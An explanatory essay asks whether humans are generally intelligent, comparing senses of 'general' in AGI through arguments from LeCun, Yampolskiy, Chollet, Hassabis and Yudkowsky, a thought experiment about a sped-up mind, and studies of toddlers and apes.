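# Are humans generally intelligent? The meaning of "general" in AGI and the thought experiment of a sped-up mind

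## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an AI system with general intelligence, which is the ability to perform, or learn to perform, a wide range of tasks. Most definitions set the required range by comparison with humans. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, gives the common definition in its briefing *AGI*, describing a hypothetical system that would match or exceed humans on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, calls human intelligence general because it lets people cook, read, argue, do mathematics and enjoy a film, and describes AGI as the intelligence of a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

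This reasoning uses people both as an example of general intelligence and as the measure of it. If "general" just means "as broad as a person", then "humans are generally intelligent" is true by definition and gives no information about how broad human intelligence is. The claim could be false, and would need evidence, if "general" were defined independently of people.

In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A tester asks it to multiply 317 by 913. It fails, and its makers reply that most people would fail too. Yampolskiy concludes that AGI and human-level AI, terms that researchers use interchangeably, mean different things. The example shows that "human-level" implies human gaps in ability, but it doesn't by itself establish his conclusion, since a system can have a few gaps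 and still be very broad.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises two objections to defining AGI as "human-level" intelligence. First, people's abilities vary enormously with schooling, culture and the tools at hand, so it is unclear which human is the standard. Second, any person's competence reflects adaptation to a narrow set of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, deals with the first objection by stipulating a standard, the median person on most cognitive tasks. This doesn't answer the second objection, on which prominent researchers disagree. Yann LeCun calls human intelligence specialised (fitted by its structure to some kinds of problem at the expense of others), while Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, calls it extremely general. Some of that disagreement is about what "general" means.

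### Three senses of "general"

On an ordinary workday, a nurse reads a drug chart, finds a vein, notices that a patient is frightened and calms him, argues with a pharmacist and drives home through traffic. She has never played chess, studied Portuguese or learned to weld. If "general" refers to what she can do today, her range is wide but excludes all three.

If "general" refers to what a person can learn, it covers skills she doesn't have yet. Someone who has never played chess could learn the rules from a friend in an evening, and after some years of practice she might play decently for a club. She could also learn Portuguese or welding. Her range in this sense is far larger than she will ever use, because one life is too short to learn everything she could. It also depends on a standard that people often leave unstated. Chess counts if she only has to reach some skill eventually, but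 not if she has to match the best machine within a year.

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) distinguish two views of general intelligence. The actual view concerns what a system can already do, and the potential view concerns what it can learn to do. A system can be general on one view but not the other. For example, a newborn can do almost nothing but can learn a great deal, while a program might handle a thousand office tasks and be unable to learn another.

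Another sense of "general" makes no reference to people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would apply equally to humans, dogs, flies and robots. They proposed to score an agent by how well it does across all computable environments, meaning every situation that a computer program could generate, including the rewards for what the agent does. Simpler environments count for more: each extra bit in the shortest program that produces an environment halves its weight. Chess and the hospital ward are two of infinitely many environments. Others are unlike anything the nurse has met, such as one that rewards her only when she correctly says whether a forty-digit number is prime. She would score above zero but well below the maximum. Any machine would also fall short of the maximum because, as Genewein and colleagues note, the agent with the highest possible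 score is incomputable, meaning that no program can implement it exactly, though better and better programs can approach it.

Depending on the sense of "general", the same nurse is general with a gap at chess, general with chess included, or not general in any full sense. So someone who calls people general because they can learn chess doesn't yet contradict someone who denies it because of the forty-digit numbers. People can still disagree once these senses are separated. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) distinguishes learning any computable task from doing well in all computable environments, and denies that humans can do either.

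### Where the term came from

The word "general" entered the name "artificial general intelligence" without much deliberation. The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried about what automated factories and armies would do to the balance of power. His definition already used humans as the standard and included speed. He described AGI as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and is usable in nearly any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

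The paper had little to do with the term's later spread. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad capabilities and disliked their working title, "Real AI". He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-authored the universal measure, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005. Goertzel learned that Gubrud had used the phrase first only some years after adopting it. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term caught on among computer scientists frustrated with the state of their field.

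Goertzel never took the "general" in "artificial general intelligence" literally. He calls the word problematic because every real system has limits and handles some kinds of problem better than others, though some systems are more general than others. He did like the name's similarity to the psychologists' "g factor", but that similarity has caused some confusion.

### The g factor measures something else

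Early in the twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test, such as verbal reasoning, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and summarise it with a statistical quantity, g, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a given test. The further claim that g corresponds to a single ability inside each person's head is controversial, as *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a standard adult IQ test, points out.

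Either way, g describes how people differ from one another, not how broad the species' abilities are. In a town of a million identical people, scores would not vary, so there would be no correlations and no g, yet each person could still learn trades and languages. If an animal species had only three skills, and individuals good at one tended to be good at the other two, the species would show a strong g despite its very narrow abilities.

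The way psychologists build tests widens the distance. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe that test designers drop the items everyone solves and the items no one solves, because these don't distinguish one person from another. A task no human can do therefore never appears on the test, even if another kind of mind might find it simple. Legg and Hutter rejected IQ for a related reason. An IQ score places a person relative to a group, and they thought an absolute measure was more meaningful for machines, whose performance can differ by many orders of magnitude and keeps changing.

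Hernández-Orallo and colleagues try to measure the breadth of a single agent without comparing it to a population. They plot the agent's success rate against the difficulty of the task. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is high when the agent solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and nearly nothing beyond it. Their worked example has two agents, here called A and B, which both average 0.625 over six tasks. By this measure B is more general, even though A scores something on every task and B fails two outright. B is reliable on the easy items and does worse only as they get harder, while A fails every item in one subject, including the easy ones.

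In one dataset, a machine solving letter-series puzzles was more capable but less general than a human participant. In a different benchmark, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Each result covers one test and concerns only what agents can already do, so the results don't settle how broadly humans can learn. They do show that "how good" and "how broad" are separate questions, which the phrase "general intelligence" combines.

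### Turing machines, priors and free lunches

Arguments about what humans could learn in principle borrow from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules such as "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move one square left and go to state 7". A calculation is "computable" if some Turing machine can carry it out, and the widely accepted view is that this includes every calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Turing also showed that a single machine can imitate any other if the other machine's rules are written on its tape. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory. In practice, it may need a billion years for a sum that a calculator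 does at once.

A finite-state machine has the table of rules but no tape. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, a push locks it again, and it keeps no record of how many people have gone through. A finite-state machine's only memory is its current state, so it cannot do some simple jobs in full. Checking that the brackets in a formula match requires counting how many are open, and a machine with ten states can no longer keep count once the brackets nest about ten deep. Strictly speaking, every laptop is a finite-state machine too, because its memory is finite. But *n* bits of memory allow 2ⁿ states, which is about 10³⁰ for only a hundred bits, so the limit is seldom noticeable.

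A prior is what a learner assumes about the world before it sees any data on the task. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. Infinitely many rules fit those four numbers but give a different next number, so the expectation of 10 comes from a prior about which rules are likely.

The no-free-lunch theorem shows how much a learner depends on such assumptions. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997, for methods of search and optimisation, but the same idea applies to learning. Suppose each of four boxes holds a red or a blue ball, so there are sixteen possible arrangements. A learner opens three boxes and guesses the colour in the fourth. Whatever it has seen, two arrangements remain possible, one with red in the last box and one with blue, and its guess is right in one of them. Over all sixteen arrangements, every guessing rule is therefore right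 eight times, whether the rule is "same as the others", "the opposite of the others" or "always blue". A learner does better than chance only if some arrangements are more likely than others and its prior gives more weight to the likelier ones.

The theorem depends on counting those sixteen arrangements equally. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, points out that the tasks our universe presents are far from evenly spread over all conceivable problems. Legg and Hutter's measure is also uneven, giving more weight to simple environments, so it can rank one learner above another.

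### The same mind, run faster

Turing completeness is defined without a time limit, but humans have only a lifetime in which to think. To separate what a mind can compute in principle from what it has time to compute, we can imagine a human mind that runs *k* times faster than normal but is otherwise unchanged: it has the same neurons in the same arrangement, the same memory capacity, the same priors, and the same way of learning from experience. We call *k* the speed-up factor. In *t* hours of clock time, this mind lives through *k* × *t* hours of subjective time, which is time as the mind experiences it. If *k* is a thousand, it does about 2.7 years of thinking in a day, and if *k* is a million, it does a year of thinking in about 32 seconds.

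Writers on AI have long considered such speeds. Gubrud remarked in 1997 that electronic components already passed signals a million times faster than neurons, though this leaves open how fast a whole mind could run. Genewein and colleagues list among the advantages of digital systems that their operators can speed them up, slow them down or halt them. In Yampolskiy's summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes "speed" superintelligence, which is like a faster human, from "quality" superintelligence, which does what humans can't.

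The thought experiment is about whether speeding up a mind changes its eventual range, the set of tasks it could master if it had no deadline. For example, could a sped-up nurse learn things she could never have learned at normal speed, or would she only learn the same things sooner?

A longer life at normal speed is a different assumption from a faster mind, although both can supply the same amount of thought. A mind that runs a hundred times faster for fifty years and a person who lives and studies for five thousand both get five thousand years of thinking, and both have to fit what they learn into one ordinary brain. But the long-lived person also gets five thousand years of events in the world, such as conversations, harvests and decade-long experiments. The fast mind gets only fifty years of these, and they seem very slow to it. At *k* = 100, a chess opponent who thinks for one minute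 keeps it waiting for what feels like an hour and forty minutes. The fast mind does finish its thinking sooner, since it can complete a century of reflection within a year.

The comparison also assumes that the fast mind does not age faster. If ageing sped up along with thought, the mind would still live seventy subjective years, but in less calendar time, and would gain no extra thinking. This matters for a test Yampolskiy suggests for what humans cannot learn, which estimates how long a task would take at average human speed and counts it as out of reach if it would take more than 120 years, a generous human lifespan. A subject that needs six hundred years of solitary study is out of reach by that test, but a mind at *k* = 10 that aged at the normal rate would finish it in sixty calendar years.

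## The case that human intelligence is specialised

Speeding up a mind leaves its structure unchanged, so what it could achieve with more thinking time depends partly on what that structure rules out. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks the structure of the human mind rules out almost everything. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that at an event in Paris he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", and said that Meta preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence". In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that the concept "makes absolutely no sense", since people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and humans only seem general to themselves.

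LeCun set out his two main arguments in a 2019 interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. Both start from the optic nerve, but one is about how the brain is wired and the other about how many different things a brain could compute.

### Shuffling the optic nerve

About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun simplifies by treating each fibre as either active or inactive, so one eye sends a million bits to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. The fibres keep their layout, so neighbouring points in a scene reach cells that lie close together in the cortex, and those cells connect mainly to their neighbours. This suits the world we live in because neighbouring points usually belong to the same object, and an edge or a corner is a pattern among nearby points. Engineers build the same assumption into convolutional networks, image-recognition programs whose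 units each process a small patch of the picture.

Suppose a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that permanently reconnects the fibres in a random order. The device destroys no information. A table showing where each fibre went would fit in about 2.5 megabytes, and a computer with that table could restore every image immediately. LeCun predicts that the child would still never learn to see as well as other people. Signals from neighbouring points in the scene would reach cells far apart in the cortex, and those cells lack the connections the brain would need to discover that the points are neighbours.

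If he is right, the visual cortex is specialised for ordinary scenes, because the same short connections that help it with them make it fail on shuffled ones. An artificial network in which every unit receives every input would learn shuffled and ordinary pictures equally well, but it usually needs more examples than a convolutional network to learn the ordinary ones. Running the child's brain faster wouldn't solve the problem, since a faster brain has the same connections.

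However, LeCun reports no experiment, and he calls the argument "quasi-mathematical". Brains change their wiring with experience, and experiments on rewired senses give some idea of how much. Even in the shuffled signal, fibres from neighbouring points still tend to be active together, and a learner with enough long-range connections could use that to work out the original layout. LeCun predicts only that the child would not see as well as she otherwise could, and she might still see well enough to cross a room. Yampolskiy therefore overstates the case when he cites it as a task that no human could learn.

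### Counting functions

The second argument uses the same million bits. Suppose the visual cortex has to decide whether a scene contains a cat. This task is a Boolean function, which here means a rule that assigns a yes or a no to every possible pattern of active and inactive fibres. Two fibres can form four patterns (neither active, only the first, only the second, both), and each pattern can get a yes or a no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. In general, *n* fibres give 2ⁿ patterns and 2^(2ⁿ) functions.

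| Fibres | Input patterns | Yes/no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1,024, or about 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

The interview transcript gives the number of functions as "two to the one million", but that is the number of input patterns. The argument depends on the far larger number in the last column.

If a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between nerve cells) and each takes 32 bits to describe, describing them all takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. The synapses can therefore be set in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) ways. Each setting gives at most one function, so the brain could compute at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of these functions across all its possible settings.

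Both totals are powers of two, so we can compare them by their exponents. The brain's exponent, 3.2 × 10¹⁵, has 16 digits, while the exponent for all the functions, 2^1,000,000, has 301,030. The brain's share is one in 2^(2^1,000,000 − 3.2 × 10¹⁵), and the subtraction barely changes the exponent. A better estimate of the number of synapses wouldn't matter, since even a brain a trillion times larger would have an exponent of only 28 digits. LeCun concludes that "we are ridiculously specialized".

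The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every physical machine. A one-terabyte disk can store the full table of a 42-input yes/no function, and the brain's 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits could store the table of a 51-input one. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, make the same calculation for artificial neural networks and find that beyond 260 inputs, a typical function takes more bits to describe than the universe has atoms. A fly, a chess champion and a data centre can each compute practically none of the possible million-input functions.

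If that makes humans specialised, everything else is specialised too, so the word does not distinguish humans from anything else. Some proponents of the view accept this. According to The New Atlantis, the writer Kevin Kelly holds that humans do not have general-purpose minds "and neither will AIs". Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no system with finite resources could be good at everything computable. Their position is consistent, but it means the count is no reason to call a human less general than some other possible mind.

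### Most of those functions have no pattern

The count also gives every function equal weight, and a typical one is like a table filled in by tossing a coin for each row. A learner could only memorise the rows it has seen. As with the fourth box in the no-free-lunch example, it could do no better than chance on the others.

Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact. It is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given piece of data. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. But there are too few short programs for most data to be like this. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states more generally that all but exponentially few sequences of a given length have nearly the highest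 possible complexity, yet such sequences are extremely uncommon in practice.

Lin and colleagues use three features of physics to explain why the data people encounter are so much simpler. We can illustrate the effect of each with a microphone recording. Suppose the recording consists of air pressures at 1,000 successive moments, and we want a formula for the probability of any given recording. With no restrictions, the formula could need astronomically many numbers.

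1. Physical laws tend to be of low order, which here means that the formula contains only single pressures and products of two. It then needs 501,501 numbers.
2. Physical influences are local. If each pressure interacts directly only with the ones just before and after it, 2,000 numbers are enough.
3. The laws are symmetric. If the same rule holds at every moment, the formula needs three numbers.

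Lin and colleagues add that complicated things in the world form through a sequence of simple steps. The standard model of particle physics has 32 parameters, and in principle these determine how likely every possible megapixel picture of a galaxy is. They caution that simple laws can still produce data that look messy if we observe only some of the variables, or scrambled combinations of them.

The cortex's short connections act as a prior that the world is local, and physics is local everywhere, not just where humans live. This prior makes a brain worse at interpreting the shuffled pictures from a shuffled optic nerve, but hardly anything in nature produces such pictures, so the brain loses little by having it.

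LeCun anticipated part of this reply. In the AI Podcast interview, he describes a box of gas. We measure a few numbers, such as its pressure, volume and temperature, and treat the position and momentum of every molecule as heat. He suggests that there might be strong structure in how the molecules move which "we are just not wired to perceive". That could be true, and some data with a short description do look like noise. For example, a short program and a key produce encrypted messages, and without the key neither people nor computers can find the pattern. But the function count is no evidence that the gas is like this, because nearly all of the functions counted have no short description, and a better-wired observer would find no pattern in them either.

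### No free lunch, and its limits

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from the no-free-lunch theorem and from limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better on those. They add that fully general planning quickly becomes intractable, whereas an agent that handles only some kinds of situation can exploit their regularities and avoid the worst cases.

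The argument about energy works only if effort spent on one task does nothing for the others, but such effort often helps a lot. A child who learns to read can use that skill in law, chemistry and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks at once helps when the tasks share structure, though it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity.

The argument therefore depends on how much structure real problems share. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that they share a great deal, and that a preference for simple answers is sufficient for learning wherever the data are simple. This preference is still a prior, so the theorem stands, but it is a very broad one that helps with faces, grammar and the orbits of planets. The theorem shows that every successful learner must have some bias, but not that the human bias is narrow.

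Yampolskiy says that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them, but the theorem would still apply because the rule for choosing is itself an algorithm. In the example of the four boxes, a learner could have both the "same as the others" and the "opposite of the others" rules and pick one after seeing three balls. It would still be right in eight of the sixteen arrangements.

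François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which Yampolskiy quotes, distinguishes three ranges of tasks that these arguments often conflate. The widest includes every possible task, and the no-free-lunch theorem averages over this range. The next includes the tasks that something could practically tackle in our universe, and Chollet calls competence across them "universality". The narrowest includes only tasks within human experience. He calls competence across these "generality", and says it is general only "in a limited sense".

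Nobody is competent across the widest range of problems. The serious disagreement is over how much of the middle range people cover. Neither counting possible functions nor citing the no-free-lunch theorem can settle that. The evidence has to come from problems that have a pattern but that people still fail to solve.

### Problems with a pattern that people fail at

Chess is the usual example of human specialisation. LeCun said in the December 2025 podcast that people are terrible at it because good play means exploring a tree of possible moves, and humans lack the speed and memory for that. If each position offers about thirty moves, looking two moves ahead for each side means considering about 810,000 sequences. Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, as their example because nobody can blame his weaknesses on a lack of practice. He represents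 the limit of what human adaptation has achieved at chess, yet writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard.

They connect this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with some things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at some things people find hard, such as chess. In a 1998 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human competence as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, which flooded first. Theorem proving and chess are the foothills. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks, because survival depended on them for so long.

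The paradox is good evidence that how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is, and that evolution gave people a large head start on some tasks. It is weaker evidence that people cannot learn the others. People do learn chess, and according to The Decoder, Demis Hassabis replied to LeCun that it is amazing they could invent it at all. Carlsen is a failure at chess only by the standard of the best machine. LeCun also cites speed and memory in his explanation, but a mind could have too little of both for chess without having the wrong structure for it.

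A better test compares two problems that are mathematically almost the same. Chollet gives an example from research on the travelling salesperson problem, in which people try to draw the shortest loop through all the dots on a page. People are fairly good at this by eye. When asked for the longest loop instead, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes next to the farthest unvisited dot. A program that works from a table of distances can treat the two tasks alike, since subtracting every distance from one large number turns the longest loop into the shortest. The difference therefore comes from human perception, which picks out short, smooth paths much better than long ones.

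That is a real bias, and it concerns a problem with plenty of structure. But the result describes what people do at first sight, unaided. Anyone who has read the crude rule in the last paragraph could apply it with a ruler. So the experiment shows specialisation in what people can already do, but is weaker evidence about what they could learn. Chollet's other examples differ in how much learning or tools can help. Multiplying ten-digit numbers is too hard for people to do in their heads because it needs a large working memory, but writing the steps on paper largely solves that problem. He also says that humans are effectively unable to handle spaces of four or more dimensions. Mathematicians can calculate in such spaces, but the algebra doesn't let them picture a four-dimensional shape the way they picture a cube.

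Another argument compares people with animals. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do, and Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation. Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who thought that since dogs smell odours we cannot, and there is light we cannot see, it should not surprise us if there are thoughts we cannot think. The analogy is suggestive but loose, because an instrument can make up for a missing sense, such as the ability to see ultraviolet light, but not for a brain's inability to form a thought. Hamming also gives no example of such a thought.

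### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy claims to prove that humans are not general intelligences. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so one task that some agent can learn and no human can is enough to show that humans aren't general. Humans may still be able to learn infinitely many things, just as there are infinitely many even numbers even though they don't include every number.

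His candidates are things that narrow AI programs already did when he wrote. Programs estimated a speaker's face from a voice recording, recovered passwords from the sound of typing, and judged a person's age, gender and smoking status from a photograph of the retina. These are good examples because the patterns certainly exist and most people would never have guessed that they do.

He doesn't show that people can't learn them. In the studies he cites, machines succeed, but he offers no trial in which people practised for years with feedback and still failed. He says only that unaided humans are "unlikely to be able to learn" such tasks, and that his conclusion holds if the tasks are in fact impossible for them. He needs this caution because one of his first examples of human weakness is that most people can't memorise a phone number they have just been given, yet his own footnote adds that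 someone has memorised 100,000 digits of π using special mnemonics.

Even if humans could not learn one of the candidate tasks, it would follow that they lack general intelligence only under an all-or-nothing definition. That definition would exclude a mind that could learn every task but one, just as it excludes a goldfish. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes with approval, Chollet describes general intelligence as a spectrum rather than something a system simply has or lacks. On that view, a single unlearnable task would show that humans fall short of the top of the spectrum, which few people would dispute, but not how far short.

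### Why people might feel general anyway

LeCun argues that human intelligence seems general to us because it is general across the tasks we can imagine, and we can't imagine tasks outside our comprehension. Goldfeder and colleagues write that "we can't perceive our blind spots". Yampolskiy compares researchers to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. They test for intelligence in the areas that people understand, and find that people do well.

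Being unable to name a task that humans couldn't learn is weak evidence that humans are general, since a narrow mind might be just as unable to name one. But this doesn't show that human blind spots are large, because a mind with hardly any would have the same difficulty.

People can also find some of their blind spots indirectly. They learned about ultraviolet light through instruments, and about patterns in retinal photographs through software. LeCun's function count is another example, since it is a human argument about functions that no human brain could compute. So "outside our comprehension" covers at least two kinds of task. People can describe some tasks but not do them, and the list of these is growing. There may also be tasks that people cannot even describe. These would matter most for the claim that humans are specialised, but nobody can give an example, because that would require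 describing one.

### Finite time, memory and attention

Hassabis's main answer to LeCun is that the brain is approximately a Turing machine and so could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that this is "far from an obvious fact" and that it misses the point even if true, because people have finite time, memory and attention, and within those limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

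The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Every function in LeCun's count is computable, because each is a finite table that a Turing machine with enough tape could look up. The count therefore doesn't refute Hassabis's claim in theory, though Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the claim doesn't help in practice, since the table would not fit in the universe. But they still measure the share of functions humans can handle against the number of possible functions, and by that measure a computer of any size does no better than a person.

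Their reply is more persuasive about structured problems, where limits on memory, time and attention need to be considered separately. Someone who multiplies ten-digit numbers in her head and keeps losing the carried digits lacks memory, so a sheet of paper would help her more than another hour. Someone who needs six hundred years to master a subject lacks time, which paper alone can't give him. Limits on attention are harder to remove. If understanding a problem required holding fifty interacting parts in mind at once, a person could write them all down and study them for a century, and might still only ever see a few of them together.

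## The case that humans are general compared with other minds

LeCun and Yampolskiy cite ways that humans fall short of an ideal mind or the best machine. Every physical mind falls far short of an ideal one, so other researchers compare people with animals and existing programs instead. They treat generality as a matter of degree and think people have far more of it than any other animal.

### General and universal intelligence

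Demis Hassabis took this position in his public reply to LeCun in December 2025. According to The Decoder, he wrote that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The quoted posts don't define universal intelligence, but it most naturally means competence at every possible task, which Hassabis doesn't claim people have. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he denies that this makes the human brain narrow, since it evolved for hunting and gathering and has also produced chess, science and the Boeing 747.

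Natural selection shapes a brain only for problems that affect survival and reproduction over many generations. The Boeing 747 first flew in 1969, and skill at aerodynamics did not help its designers' distant ancestors have more children. The abilities the designers used must therefore have evolved for other purposes, yet they also worked on a problem far removed from those purposes.

Chess is the weakest of the three examples. People invented it and kept playing it because they could learn and enjoy it, so it was bound to suit human minds. Aircraft are better evidence, since air behaves the same way whether or not people find it easy to understand. But the problem of blind spots remains, because nobody can list the laws of nature that people have missed.

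### Bees, beavers and coin flips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares human learning with animal instinct in *general intelligence*, an entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital. He observes that bees are born able to build hives and beavers to build dams, while a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of human DNA and have brains a third as large, yet people learn a far wider variety of things. Yudkowsky calls whatever explains this difference "general intelligence".

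*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests how one learner can be broader than another. Alice and Beth have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, then separately memorises the turns to her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been and plan around rush-hour traffic. Learning like Beth's helps with many tasks at once, including ones the learner didn't have in mind.

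François Chollet took the opposite view in a 2017 essay, arguing that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human. Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the problem of being human is much broader, which is why people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. The Moon has no air, but past experience is still a guide to the future there, since an electron, for example, has the same charge as it had yesterday. In a universe without such regularities, he says, people would stop functioning too. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* lists places in our own universe where almost any human plan would quickly fail, such as the deep sea and the Earth's crust. People do visit the deep sea, but only in vessels, just as they walked on the Moon only in spacesuits, so the Moon example relies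 on what people can build as well as on what they can learn.

Yudkowsky makes his ordering more precise with four ways of predicting the next flip of a coin:

1. A fixed rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. No rule does better on a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, but this one does badly on most other coins.
2. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips so far. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is one half before any flips and five sixths after four heads in a row. Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73 per cent coin, and it can learn a 7 per cent coin too.
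3. A person also notices patterns in the order of the flips. If the sequence is HTTHTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule moves towards a one-in-three chance of heads on every flip, while a person becomes nearly certain of each one.
4. A Solomonoff inductor, an idealised predictor, considers every program that could have produced the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. It would learn any sequence that a short program can generate, but no real computer can run it.

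Yudkowsky ranks these from least to most general by how wide a range of realistic environments each can handle. By the no-free-lunch theorem, none of them beats a constant 50–50 guess when averaged over all possible sequences. But being broader can do little harm. Suppose 200 flips of a fair coin give 100 heads. Laplace's rule gives that exact sequence about an eleventh of the probability that the constant guess does. If a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time gives 146 heads in 200 flips, Laplace's rule gives the sequence about 270 million times more probability than the constant guess. In a world with many patterns, a learner gains far more from looking for them than it loses when there are none.

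People are not at the top of this ranking, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that they are perfectly general. His Arbital entry shows that it is easy to design a task that only one mind can do. A programmer picks a long random string and computes its hash, a fingerprint that is easy to calculate from the string but, if the method is secure, practically impossible to reverse. A trivial program that stores the string can give it when shown the hash, but no other mind that fits in the physical universe could work it out without spying on or tricking the program. Yampolskiy's all-or-nothing definition would therefore exclude even a superintelligence. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to conclude from such tasks that there is nothing remarkable about how much more people learn than chimpanzees do.

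### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

He attributes the human advantage to a set of shared abilities that help with many kinds of problem. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested a simple version of that idea. If people just have larger all-purpose brains, with better memory and faster learning, young children should outdo apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If people instead have special skills for taking part in a culture, children should lead mainly on social tasks.

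The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Ten tasks were physical, such as tracking food as an experimenter moved the cups that hid it, or judging which of two quantities was larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do. The tests took each participant three to five hours over several days.

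| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Finding a hidden reward from its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, although the chimpanzees were much better at using the stick. The children's largest lead was in copying a solution they had just watched.

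This supports the view that human intelligence starts out specialised, because toddlers show no all-round advantage over chimpanzees. It is much weaker evidence that human intelligence stays narrow. Being good at learning from others is a special skill, but it gives a child access to whatever the people around her know, including reading and algebra. Herrmann and colleagues themselves call these social skills a "bootstrap" for the rest of human cognition.

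They also offer an interpretation closer to Yudkowsky's. Children did better than both ape species on three of the four tasks about physical causes, all but the one with the stick. The distinctive human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* objects that such studies mix up species with other differences, such as the test setting and the participants' preparation and age. In Herrmann's study, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, some apes worked through a mesh panel, and each child had a parent in the room. Humans also designed and ran all the tests. Herrmann's team replies that the children were shyer than the apes around new people and objects, and that shyness did not predict scores on the social tasks.

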